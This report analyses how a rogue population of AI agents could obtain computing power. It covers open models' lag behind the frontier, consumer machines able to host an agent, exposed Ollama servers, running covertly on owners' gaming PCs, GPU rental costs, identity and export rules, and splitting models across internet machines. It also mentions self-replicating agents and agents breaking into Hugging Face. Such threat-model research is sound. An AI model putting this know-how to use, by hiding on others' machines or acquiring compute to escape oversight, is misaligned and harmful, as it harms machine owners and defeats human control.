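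AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber tasks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, but they suggest that open models are further behind on long tasks, which are the ones that matter for an autonomous agent.

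In October, Epoch AI used its own cyber index to measure a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown since AISI's study.

None of these figures applies to home computers. GLM-5.2 takes up about 370 GB at 4 bits per weight, more than ten times the memory of an RTX 5090.

### Progress at a constant size

The clearest evidence that small models are improving comes from successive models with the same number of parameters. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April 2026 and Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August, less than four months later. The table shows some of the scores it published for both.

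| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (long programming tasks) | 13.3 | 42.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (tasks passed at the first attempt) | 10.6 | 20.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 63.9 | 84.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63.4 | 73.0 |
| HLE (exam questions in many subjects) | 24.0 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.8 | 89.2 |

All these figures come from Alibaba. Kim's trial supports the newer model's DeepSWE score, since the model solved 39 percent of the tasks, but no similar trial has checked the older model's 13.3. Some of the gain may come from the harness, since Qwen lists broader support for popular harnesses among the improvements in Qwen3.8-27B. Tuning to one harness is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because the newer model also scores much higher on the independent Artificial Analysis index.

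The score on DeepSWE tripled while the score on GPQA Diamond barely changed, partly because errors compound over 150 tool calls. If a model can't recover from errors, cutting its error rate per call from 1.3 to 0.6 percent is enough to triple the score.

The difference also shows that a model's lag on science questions is a poor guide to how well it works as an agent. Qwen3.6-27B scored 87.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, while the best score in Epoch's 2025 data was 87 percent, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. By that measure Qwen3.6-27B was at most about nine months behind the frontier, but it finished only one in eight of the long programming tasks.

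Small models have improved even more over a longer period. RedMonk (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from July 2023 scored 15 percent and an 8-billion-parameter Granite model from May 2026 scored 93 percent. But frontier models have long scored close to the maximum on GSM8K, so the Granite model's score doesn't show that it is near the frontier.

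Some researchers have tried to turn such gains into a rate. The "densing law", from a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, holds that the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every 3.5 months:

parameters needed after t months = parameters needed now × 2^(−t / 3.5)

*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) cites this law, which was fitted to 51 open base models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programs. Base models have not had the training that turns a model into an assistant or agent. The law therefore describes a past trend on short tests, and long agent tasks may follow a different one.

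Two related measures show fast progress, but neither concerns model size directly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of better hardware and economic forces. A developer could use more efficient training to make a better 27-billion-parameter model or a much larger one.

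### Whether the lag will hold

Thompson argues in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a presentation from MIT, that securing the weights of large models is crucial if only they have advanced abilities, but that if small models keep up, those abilities spread widely, including to cybercriminals.

Somala and Emberson give three reasons for the short lag they found: open models have grown at a similar rate to closed ones, distillation works, and graphics cards keep improving. Hardware seems to be the least important. Going from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised the limit on model size from 28 to 40 billion parameters, but at the rate given by the densing law, better training would produce an equivalent gain in under two months.

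Osman, whose company Osmantic helps customers run AI on their own hardware, forecast in mid-2026 that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. He calls the forecast conservative. The densing law gives a similar date, since shrinking a model from 744 billion parameters to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or about 17 months.

Osman's forecast came true almost immediately on the August version of the Artificial Analysis index. On the harder October version, however, Qwen3.8-27B is well behind GLM-5.2's successor. Osman did not say which test should be used to judge the forecast, and any forecast of this kind needs to specify one.

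In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder looks further ahead, to when laptops can run models that match Anthropic's most capable models of 2026. His dates are cautious because he assumes laptop hardware won't improve. But they refer only to benchmark scores, and he expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

One reason for doubt is that frontier models are growing much faster than the memory on gaming cards. By the densing law, it would take 15 months to shrink a model with GLM-5.2's 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on an RTX 5090, and 21 months for one with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Each doubling in the size of frontier models would add 3.5 months unless training methods also improved faster. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that far fewer people today can afford to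 run a leading system than can download one.

Small models can also store fewer facts, which lowers their scores on tests of specialist knowledge such as HLE. Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.8 on HLE, against 40.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but beat it at computer use by 84.3 to 72.7. Better training might therefore close the gap in office work much sooner than the gap in science.

Finally, developers could stop publishing weights. The lag would then grow by a month every month, although people could keep the models they had already downloaded. Osman argues that open models need paying business customers to survive. Alibaba has so far shown little sign of retreating. In August 2026 it published the weights of a model from its largest class, Max, for the first time. But a few companies make most of the good small models, so a change of policy at one or two of them could greatly affect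 the lag.

Forecasting the lag requires weighing these reasons, not just extending a trend line. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to the lag on one benchmark and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Doubleword doubted the result and then examined 18 benchmarks. In October, Epoch still found a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber ability.

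### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

When the frontier advances faster, the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability:

gap in points = points the frontier gains per year × lag in years

Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason at length. A ten-month lag is therefore a gap of nearly 12 points at the faster rate and 5 at the slower one.

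The gap in what models can do may grow even if the gap in points stays the same. Suppose the longest task that frontier models can finish doubles every six months, and small models stay a year behind. When the small model can finish a one-hour task, the frontier model can finish a four-hour task. A year later the limits are four hours and sixteen, so the difference has grown from 3 hours to 12.

A lag can also be measured only for scores that small models have already reached. In yaroslavvb's comparison, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, but the best closed model was already nine points ahead of it. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its measured lag of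 4 to 7 months doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps. If they take two years to do so, the lag will have been two years, which no measurement made in July could have shown.

For some things a rogue agent might do, only the lag in months matters. Once a model that fits on a gaming card can break into a computer with outdated software, it can keep doing so however good frontier models become. AISI therefore describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. But if defenders use frontier models to find and remove intruders, the rogue agent's chances depend on the gap in capability between its model and theirs, and that gap could grow each year even if the lag stays at ten months.

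## Counts of consumer machines that could host an agent

The number of home computers that could host a capable agent depends mainly on how much graphics memory they have. The best public figures come from Valve's monthly hardware survey of people who use Steam, its PC game store. ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) reports that in November, 35.0 percent of the surveyed computers had 8 GB of graphics memory, 20.8 percent had 12 GB, 17.1 percent had 16 GB and 2.3 percent had 24 GB. The report leaves out less common sizes, including 32 GB.

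The latest complete source for those sizes is the September table from Valve (2026), but its figures differ greatly from November's. In September, 37.1 percent of computers had at least 16 GB. In November, the reported sizes in that range add up to only 19.4 percent, and the missing sizes are unlikely to make up the difference.

### Checking the memory figures against the cards

The September survey also lists computers by graphics card. Most card models come with a fixed amount of memory, so this list can be used to check the memory table for the same month. Three 24 GB models (the RTX 4090, the RTX 3090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX) were in 1.39 percent of computers, and the 32 GB RTX 5090 was in 0.38 percent. These four models add up to 1.8 percent of computers, compared with 7.4 percent with 24 GB or more in the memory table.

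| Graphics memory | November, sizes reported | September, memory table | September, counted from card models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or more | at least 75% | 79.6% | about 64% |
| 16 GB or more | at least 19.4% | 37.1% | 10 to 17% |
| 24 GB or more | at least 2.3% | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| 32 GB or more | not reported | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The 16 GB row has a range in the last column because three popular models come with either 8 or 16 GB. The true shares are probably a little higher than that column shows, since Valve groups 8.8 percent of computers under "other" cards, but those cards can't account for a gap of 20 points or more.

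Graphics processors that share the computer's main memory probably explain most of it. These processors are built into the main chip and have little or no memory of their own, and Windows usually lets them use up to half of the main memory. A computer with 32 GB of main memory could therefore show up as having 16 GB of graphics memory. HotHardware, a hardware news site, suspected something like this in August, when 16 GB became the most common size in the survey although older and cheaper cards still dominated the list of models.

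A change Valve made in February would have made the problem worse. According to Tom's Hardware's *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics cards*, Valve admitted that its software had misread the memory of some cards, and announced that if a computer had several graphics processors, the survey would report the one with the most memory. The share of computers listed with 512 MB, which is typical of built-in graphics, fell from 7.3 percent in November 2025 to 2.6 percent in September 2026. But a gaming PC with a 12 GB card and a built-in graphics processor that can borrow 16 GB may now count as a 16 GB machine. The September figures suggest this happened, because models normally sold with 12 GB were in nearly 16 percent of computers, yet the memory table puts only 13 percent at that size.

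The share of Steam users with 16 GB of graphics memory rose from 6.8 percent in August 2025 to almost 26 percent in July 2026 (TechRadar, 2026), then fell by 9.3 points in November alone. ITHome interprets the November shift as a sign that the new generation of mainstream cards is spreading quickly, while DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026) interprets it as waning interest in 16 GB cards. Either explanation would require about a third of the people with 16 GB to have switched to something else within a month. A change in measurement is far more likely, but it remains unconfirmed. Valve's *News & Updates* (2026), which covers the software releases from 28 October to 13 November, mentions no change to how Steam reads graphics memory.

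The November figures fit the list of cards much better. Combining the two suggests that roughly 10 to 20 percent of Steam computers have a card with at least 16 GB, 2 to 3 percent have at least 24 GB, and about half a percent have 32 GB. Valve gives percentages but not the number of computers, so these shares can't be converted into total counts. Out of every million Steam computers, 100,000 to 200,000 could hold the 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B with enough context for many long tasks, and 20,000 to 30,000 could hold a less compressed version.

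Fewer computers could run the 3-bit version at the speeds Kim measured, because Kim wrote the inference program for Nvidia's current generation of cards. In September, 4.1 percent of computers had a card from that generation that always comes with 16 GB or more. Another 3.9 percent had an RTX 5060 Ti, which has 16 GB in only one of its two versions. That makes 40,000 to 80,000 suitable computers per million.

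Disk space is much less of a constraint. About 85 percent of computers in the September survey had at least 100 GB free, several times the size of any of these files. About 41 percent had at least 500 GB free, enough for Colibrì's copy of GLM-5.2, though that copy runs too slowly for an agent.

### Who answers the survey

*Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes* (HotHardware, 2025) calls the survey's sample "supposedly random". Steam asks some users each month to take part, and those who agree send details of their computer. Valve says little else about the method. People who refuse may have different machines from people who accept, and nobody outside Valve can correct for that.

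The mix of countries also changes from month to month. The share of computers set to Simplified Chinese rose 7.4 points to 31.4 percent in September, then fell to 21.9 percent by November. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* suggests that the extra Chinese players may have skewed the September results, which reversed in October. The change greatly affected hardware shares. The RTX 5070's share rose 2.3 points to 5.9 percent in September, but ITHome puts it at 3.7 percent for November. A single month's share for one card can evidently be off by a third or more, so the estimates above are only rough ranges.

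Steam's survey covers gamers, who own more powerful graphics cards than most people, so applying its percentages to all the world's PCs would greatly overstate the number of suitable hosts. But the survey misses office workstations, rented servers and small AI desktops such as the DGX Spark, whose owners mostly have no reason to install Steam.

### Macs, shared-memory laptops and phones

Computers with a single pool of memory, such as Macs, are good hosts for their price, but the Steam survey has little data on them. Macs were only 2.25 percent of Steam computers in November. In September the survey's card list put nearly all of them under "Apple M2" (1.74 of 1.92 percent), presumably including Macs with newer chips, so the list doesn't show how many have the 32 GB that Thinking Machines recommends for Inkling 2 Mini. Even if all of them did, Macs would add at most about 20,000 machines per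 million Steam computers. More Macs are not used for games, but their number is unknown.

Laptops with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, such as the 128 GB ASUS model that Chip.pl tested, went on sale only in autumn 2026. The chip isn't named in the September list, where the smallest entry is 0.15 percent. These laptops would affect a count soon only if they sold in very large numbers. A few could still host a disproportionate number of agents, since 128 GB has room for many agents' caches.

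If deadlines don't matter, the number of PCs that could host an agent is many times the number with a large graphics card, because the model can run from main memory. Nearly 49 percent of computers in the September survey had at least 32 GB, enough to hold a 4-to-5-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B without any graphics card. But two ordinary memory modules would limit the model to about 6 tokens a second, so the writing for a long task would take over two hours.

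Phones outnumber all of these machines, but few have room for even the 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, and their limited power and cooling make hours of continuous work difficult. For now, they hardly add to the number of hosts for an agent that does long tasks.

### The memory shortage

Memory became scarce and expensive in 2026, largely in the high capacities needed to run models at home. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* puts the price of 16 GB of DDR5, the current type of main memory, at about $250 and that of 32 GB at about $450. At $14 per gigabyte, 128 GB would cost around $1,800 without a processor, although the soldered memory in laptops is priced differently. Gaming PCs now often come with 16 GB instead of 32.

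Graphics cards became more expensive too. Tom's Hardware reported in February that the shortage hit the 16 GB versions of cards hardest, and mentioned rumours that Nvidia had stopped supplying memory with its chips, which would mean card makers had to find their own. Buyers of an RTX 5060 Ti now have more reason to choose the 8 GB version over the 16 GB one. Having less memory is an inconvenience for games, but it limits a local agent to a model quantized to 2 bits with a short context, while the 16 GB card can run one that keeps nearly all its ability.

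The October drop of more than 5 points in the share of computers with 32 GB of main memory, reported by Tom's Hardware, is weak evidence of the memory shortage. The share had risen by 4.8 points in September, when the sample contained more Chinese players, and people rarely remove memory from a computer they already own. High prices mainly slow new purchases, while better small models make more of the millions of machines already in homes suitable each year. If the number of parameters needed for a given ability keeps halving in a matter of months, progress in models will add possible hosts much faster than high memory prices prevent new ones.

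Forecasts of when memory and solid-state drive prices will fall differ by years. UNIAN's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) reports that the financial company BNK expects a steep drop in mid-2027. Earlier forecasts put the end of the shortage in 2028 or later, and the memory maker SK hynix had spoken of 2030. It is hard to say which forecast deserves more weight, because SK hynix profits from high prices but also knows its own plans for new factories.

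### Model servers open to the internet

The Steam figures describe machines that could run a model, while internet scans count some of the machines that already do. Ollama, a popular program for running open models at home or on a server, normally accepts requests only from the same machine, but some owners make it reachable from outside, on purpose or by mistake.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys counted exposed Ollama servers for 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,000 hosts in 130 countries, seen 7.23 million times in total. A core of 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. According to The Hacker News (2026), a little over 30 percent of the exposed servers were in China, and the hosts included machines on home connections and in the cloud. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* adds that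 they were spread over 4,032 separately run networks.

The total is much larger than the number of hosts reachable at any one time. On average, the researchers saw each host 41 times in 293 days. If each sighting stands for one host on one day, about 25,000 hosts were reachable on a typical day, which is a seventh of the total and close to the size of the persistent core. The total may also contain duplicates, because many internet providers periodically change their customers' addresses, and a scan that identifies hosts by address would count the same computer again.

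SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48 percent of hosts, or about 84,000, had tool calling. TechInformed describes this as a capability that the hosts advertised. The harness may run on another machine or not exist, so the figure is not a count of working agents.

The count of hosts also doesn't show how capable their models were. A laptop with a 1-billion-parameter model and a server with several data-center processors each count as one host. The scan ended about seven months before Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, so every host was running an older model. Some owners whose machines have enough memory will have upgraded their models since then.

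An earlier study, done by Cisco in 2025 and mentioned by TechInformed, found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers. The 160-fold difference between the two counts does not measure growth, because Cisco used a different method and the later total accumulated over most of a year. Neither count is a good measure of how many people run models privately, because home routers normally block connections that start from outside, which hides most home servers from a scan.

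### Suitable machines that are not available

A router that hides a computer from a scan does not stop a program on that computer from connecting to the internet. An agent already running there could browse, send messages and rent services much as the owner can. Other limits matter more, starting with how long the computer is on. Suppose a gaming PC is on for eight hours a day and its owner plays for three of them. The graphics card is then free for five hours, or 21 percent of the day. Of 25,000 computers with 24 GB cards, an average of about 5,200 would be free at any moment, and most of those in the same time zone would shut down within the same few hours. These hours are guesses, but any realistic estimate would reduce the count several times over.

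Interruptions do less harm than the hours of lost computing time. Shutting the computer down erases the cache, but if the text of the session survives, a machine like the DGX Spark can reprocess it in about two minutes. A population of agents that moved its work between unreliable machines would lose some time on every move and need somewhere to store its records.

On a 16 GB machine, an agent can hardly use the card while the owner is playing a game. The 3-bit model and its cache can fill the card's memory on a long task, and a modern game needs much of that memory too. Tom's Hardware points out that games stutter badly when they run short of memory, and a gamer who has paid for a good card is likely to look for the cause. A 32 GB card could hold both, but the game and the agent would slow each other down.

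Even when the owner is not using the computer, fan noise and a higher electricity bill can reveal the agent. An RTX 5090 running at its rated power all day would add about $83 a month at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A slower card uses less power, and an agent that worked only a few hours a day might go unnoticed for a long time, particularly on a machine that its owner already leaves running. How long each host would last depends heavily on how quickly its owner would notice, which is unknown.

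## Renting graphics processors by the hour

A rogue agent on someone's gaming PC depends on the owner's habits, whereas whoever rents a machine can choose how much memory to pay for and run a model around the clock. At late-2026 prices, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B would cost roughly 20 to 90 cents an hour to run on a rented data-center card.

### Three kinds of seller

The large cloud companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) charge the most. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026) lists an Amazon server with eight H100 cards at $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 per card. Customers who reserve and pay in advance get the same server for $47.76. Google charged $88.49 an hour for its eight-card H100 server in July, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

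Specialist GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Voltage Park, rent out the same cards for less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October neocloud customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price from 34 providers was $3.53. Akash Network, which also sells computing time, puts the H100's price 83 percent above that of the older 80 GB A100, so an A100 should cost about $1.50 an hour.

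Individuals and small firms rent out their own machines on marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where prices can change abruptly. On 14 November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* showed the cheapest A100 on Vast.ai at $0.53 an hour, twice as much as a week earlier. The cheapest GTX 1660, an old gaming card, had risen more than twelvefold to $0.68.

Typical prices for gaming cards are harder to establish. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists the lowest price across more than 35 providers, which in early September was $0.06 an hour for a 24 GB RTX 4090 and $0.138 for a 32 GB RTX 5090. These must be exceptional offers, because an RTX 5090 at full power uses 11.5 cents of electricity an hour at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, which would leave its owner almost nothing. The table also includes interruptible rentals, which are cheaper because the seller can take the machine back at any time.

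The lowest price for an RTX PRO 6000 in September was $0.293 an hour, and its typical marketplace price in November was about $1.40, nearly five times as much. As a rough estimate, the same ratio would put an RTX 4090 at around $0.30 an hour and an RTX 5090 at around $0.65.

### The cost of an agent-hour

Several agents can share a card by batching, so the cost of running one of them for an hour is:

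cost per agent-hour = hourly price of the card / number of agents it holds

At 8 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B takes up 27 GB, and each agent with 92,000 tokens of context needs another 6 GB for its cache. Eight agents need 75 GB (27 + 8 × 6), which leaves 5 GB of an 80 GB card for overhead. If an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, each agent costs 34 cents an hour. The hourly cost per agent is 86 cents at Amazon's on-demand price and about 19 cents on an A100.

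Sharing an H100 among eight agents cuts each agent's speed by more than half but makes the card's total output 3.5 times as high. The card can read 3,350 GB a second from its memory. With one agent, it has to read 33 GB per token, so it can write at most 102 tokens a second. With eight, it has to read 75 GB to write one token for each, which limits each agent to 45 tokens a second.

Kim's measured speeds were a little over half the theoretical maximum. If the same ratio holds here, writing the 46,000 tokens of a long programming task would take about half an hour and cost 18 cents. Prefill and running tools would add to both the time and the cost.

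The table compares four cards at full occupancy. The GB10 is the chip in the DGX Spark, and its price is the typical Vast.ai price in November. The speeds are theoretical maximums, so the real cost per token would be higher on every card.

| Rented card | Price per hour | Agents | Cost per agent-hour | Highest tokens a second per agent | Lowest cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB (3-bit weights) | about $0.65 | 3 | $0.22 | 64 | $0.94 |
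| A100, 80 GB | about $1.50 | 8 | $0.19 | 27 | $1.92 |
| H100, 80 GB | $2.74 | 8 | $0.34 | 45 | $2.13 |
| GB10, 119 GB | $0.37 | 14 | $0.03 | 2.5 | $3.02 |

An agent-hour on the GB10 costs only 3 cents, but the agent writes fewer than 9,000 tokens in that time, and each token costs more than on any other card in the table. The cost per agent-hour is therefore a poor measure of how much work a renter can afford. The RTX 5090 appears to cost the least per token, but its price is a guess, and the result assumes that Kim's 3-bit file works as well as Kim reports.

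### What a trillion-parameter model costs

Mistral Large 4 takes up about 590 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory and cost $21.92 an hour at the neocloud price. The weights and 2.5 GB of overhead on each card leave 30 GB for caches. If each agent needs 6 GB of cache, as with Qwen3.8-27B, the server has room for five agents at $4.38 each per hour, which is 13 times the cost of an agent on the smaller model.

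A larger server makes each agent much cheaper. Nvidia's newer B200 has 192 GB of memory, according to Tunguz (2026), so a server with eight of them has 1,536 GB. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the hourly price at $9.52 per card on 28 November, or $76.16 for the server. The server would have room for about 150 agents, at 51 cents an hour each. With that many agents, the cards must read nearly the whole model and all the caches at every step, which limits each agent to about 43 tokens a second, before counting the time the cards spend exchanging data.

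A tenant with one agent therefore pays at least $22 an hour for the larger model, compared with $2.74 for the smaller one, while a tenant with 150 agents pays only about 50% more per agent. In this case the larger model, Mistral Large 4, is only six points ahead on the current Intelligence Index.

Kimi K3 did better than Qwen3.8-27B on the August version of the index, but its 1,490 GB of weights would almost fill eight B200s, so it needs a server with eight B300s. These have 288 GB each, and the server costs $86.80 an hour. Because Kimi K3's cache takes only about 2.5 GB per agent, the server could hold around 300 agents at 28 cents an hour each. The simplest way of dividing such a model across cards puts a copy of the cache on every card, which would reduce the number of agents to about 40 and raise the hourly cost of each to around $2.20.

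### Payment and identity checks

A customer needs an account and a way to pay. A bank card or transfer is usually traceable to a person or company that a bank has identified. Large cloud providers also limit how many graphics processors a new account can start, and the customer has to apply for more. A multi-year contract for many servers normally involves negotiation between two companies, so the seller learns much more about the customer than it would from a rental of a few hours.

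US law leaves most of these checks to the sellers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the first detailed requirement for US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify customers (Simpson Thacher, 2024). According to Baker Botts, the requirement would cover foreign customers, and companies would also have to report foreigners who train large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. In May 2026 VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, was still describing the rule in *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* as one that could bring new duties.

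The department has gone further with Chinese customers. In January 2026 it published a rule requiring buyers of certain chips in China and Macau to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). In November its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule on data centers in other countries, which it says is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely (BIS, 2026).

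The November rule took effect on the 19th. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million:

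TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, in one data center or several linked ones.

Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and their ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. To calculate the total, a data center may need to ask even small customers who owns them, so the rule could lead to more checks than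 the threshold suggests. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

Congress is considering several bills on cloud access to chips. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate this access much as it regulates exports of the chips themselves. The House passed it in January, but the Senate had not done so by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports on a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Members of both parties also want chip restrictions in the annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposal that would permanently ban Chinese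 remote access to the most advanced chips.

These measures mainly concern which country a customer is from. A seller could comply with the November rule without finding out whether a person or an AI agent operates an account. The 2024 proposal comes closer to a general identity check, but it too covers only foreign customers.

### Renting ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand cards

Ten H100s at the neocloud price cost $27 an hour, or about $20,000 a month, and could hold 80 agents. A shortage of cards is unlikely to prevent a rental of this size, although the renter might have to use several sellers. On 14 November, overfeed.news counted only 15 offers for one version of the RTX PRO 6000 and two for the A800, an 80 GB card, on the two marketplaces it follows. Small numbers of cards are available in many countries. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and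 colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on self-copying agents that used three A100s and an H100 from small providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

For a rogue agent, earning the money may be harder than finding the cards. Renting an H100 for a full month costs $2,000, so each of the eight agents running on it would have to earn $250 a month, or about 34 cents an hour, after any other expenses. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a September 2026 essay, predicts that some agents will eventually pay for their own computing power. It also points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not try to obtain any. It is unknown whether an agent built on a small open model could reliably earn enough to cover its share of the rent.

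Scarcity starts to matter at a thousand cards. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush for capacity at large and specialist clouds in spring 2026. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of card and that customers were holding on to the machines they had. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

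Prices kept rising after that. Since January, rents had risen by 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Advertised prices for older cards rose less. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median for cards from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100, at $1.60 in November, up from $1.35 two years earlier. The shortage therefore restricts renters who want a trillion-parameter model more than those who want Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on the older cards.

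Two Chinese offers from October show what a large order involves. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a quote of 84,000 yuan per server per month for 128 servers, or 1,024 H100s, on a five-year contract. The total is about $1.5 million a month at 7 yuan to the dollar. The provider had raised its price partly because more customers were interested. A week earlier, a Beijing buyer seeking only 16 to 32 servers had offered 88,000 yuan each, above the highest price in the regional indices, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. A tenant that wants a thousand cards therefore needs a lot of money and a seller willing to sign a long contract, and it has to compete with established companies.

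Renting 100,000 H100s would cost $2.4 billion a year at $2.74 an hour each, and the cards alone would draw 70 megawatts. Amazon's largest clusters have up to 20,000 cards, so the order would fill five of them. Split evenly among the 75 providers that Sarı tracks, it would still take more than 1,300 cards from each, many times the number the marketplaces list for any one type of large card. The order would push up prices and almost certainly be noticed. It would also compete with buyers such as SpaceX, which, according to Elon Musk, has secured $40 billion in debt to buy graphics processors and expand its data centers.

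## Trials of running one model across many machines on the internet

A server with enough memory for a trillion-parameter model costs at least $22 an hour, which a rogue population of AI agents might not be able to pay. The agents could instead try to split the model across many small machines. Researchers have run large models over the internet this way since 2022, on machines whose owners agreed to take part.

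### Dividing a model by layers

A language model processes each token in a fixed sequence of layers, and the output of one layer is the input to the next. The simplest way to divide the model, called pipeline parallelism, is to give each machine several consecutive layers. Each machine runs its layers and sends the result to the next machine. The last machine returns its result to the user's computer, which picks the next token and starts the cycle again.

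Each machine sends the next one only a list of numbers for each token. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives the length of this list as 12,288 for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. At 16 bits per number, the list takes up 24 KiB, which a connection of 100 megabits a second can send in 2 milliseconds. Each machine keeps the weights and key-value cache for its own layers.

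Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines, instead of giving each machine whole layers. The machines work on their shares of a layer at the same time and combine their results before moving to the next. This can generate each token faster, but it requires far more exchanges between machines. The open model BLOOM, for example, has 70 layers. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a typical delay between distant homes, communication alone would take at least 3.5 seconds per token. If each took 50 microseconds, which is possible over a short cable, the minimum would be 3.5 milliseconds. Tensor parallelism is therefore practical only inside one machine or between closely connected ones, as Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*.

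### The delay for each token

When layers are on different machines, the time for one token is:

time per token = computing time of all machines + delay of all transfers

Within a single session, the machines work one at a time. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) explains that each token depends on the one before it, so the first machine can't start on the next token until the last machine has finished the current one.

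With three machines, each token requires four transfers: from the user to the first machine, on to the second, on to the third and back to the user. At 50 milliseconds each, they take 200 milliseconds, so the session can't exceed 5 tokens a second. Borzunov and colleagues tested almost exactly this case, running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three servers with a simulated round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, or 50 each way. A token took 437 milliseconds with almost no delay and 637 with the delay, matching the predicted difference of 200. Replacing the old T4 graphics cards used in this test with faster ones would reduce only the 437 milliseconds.

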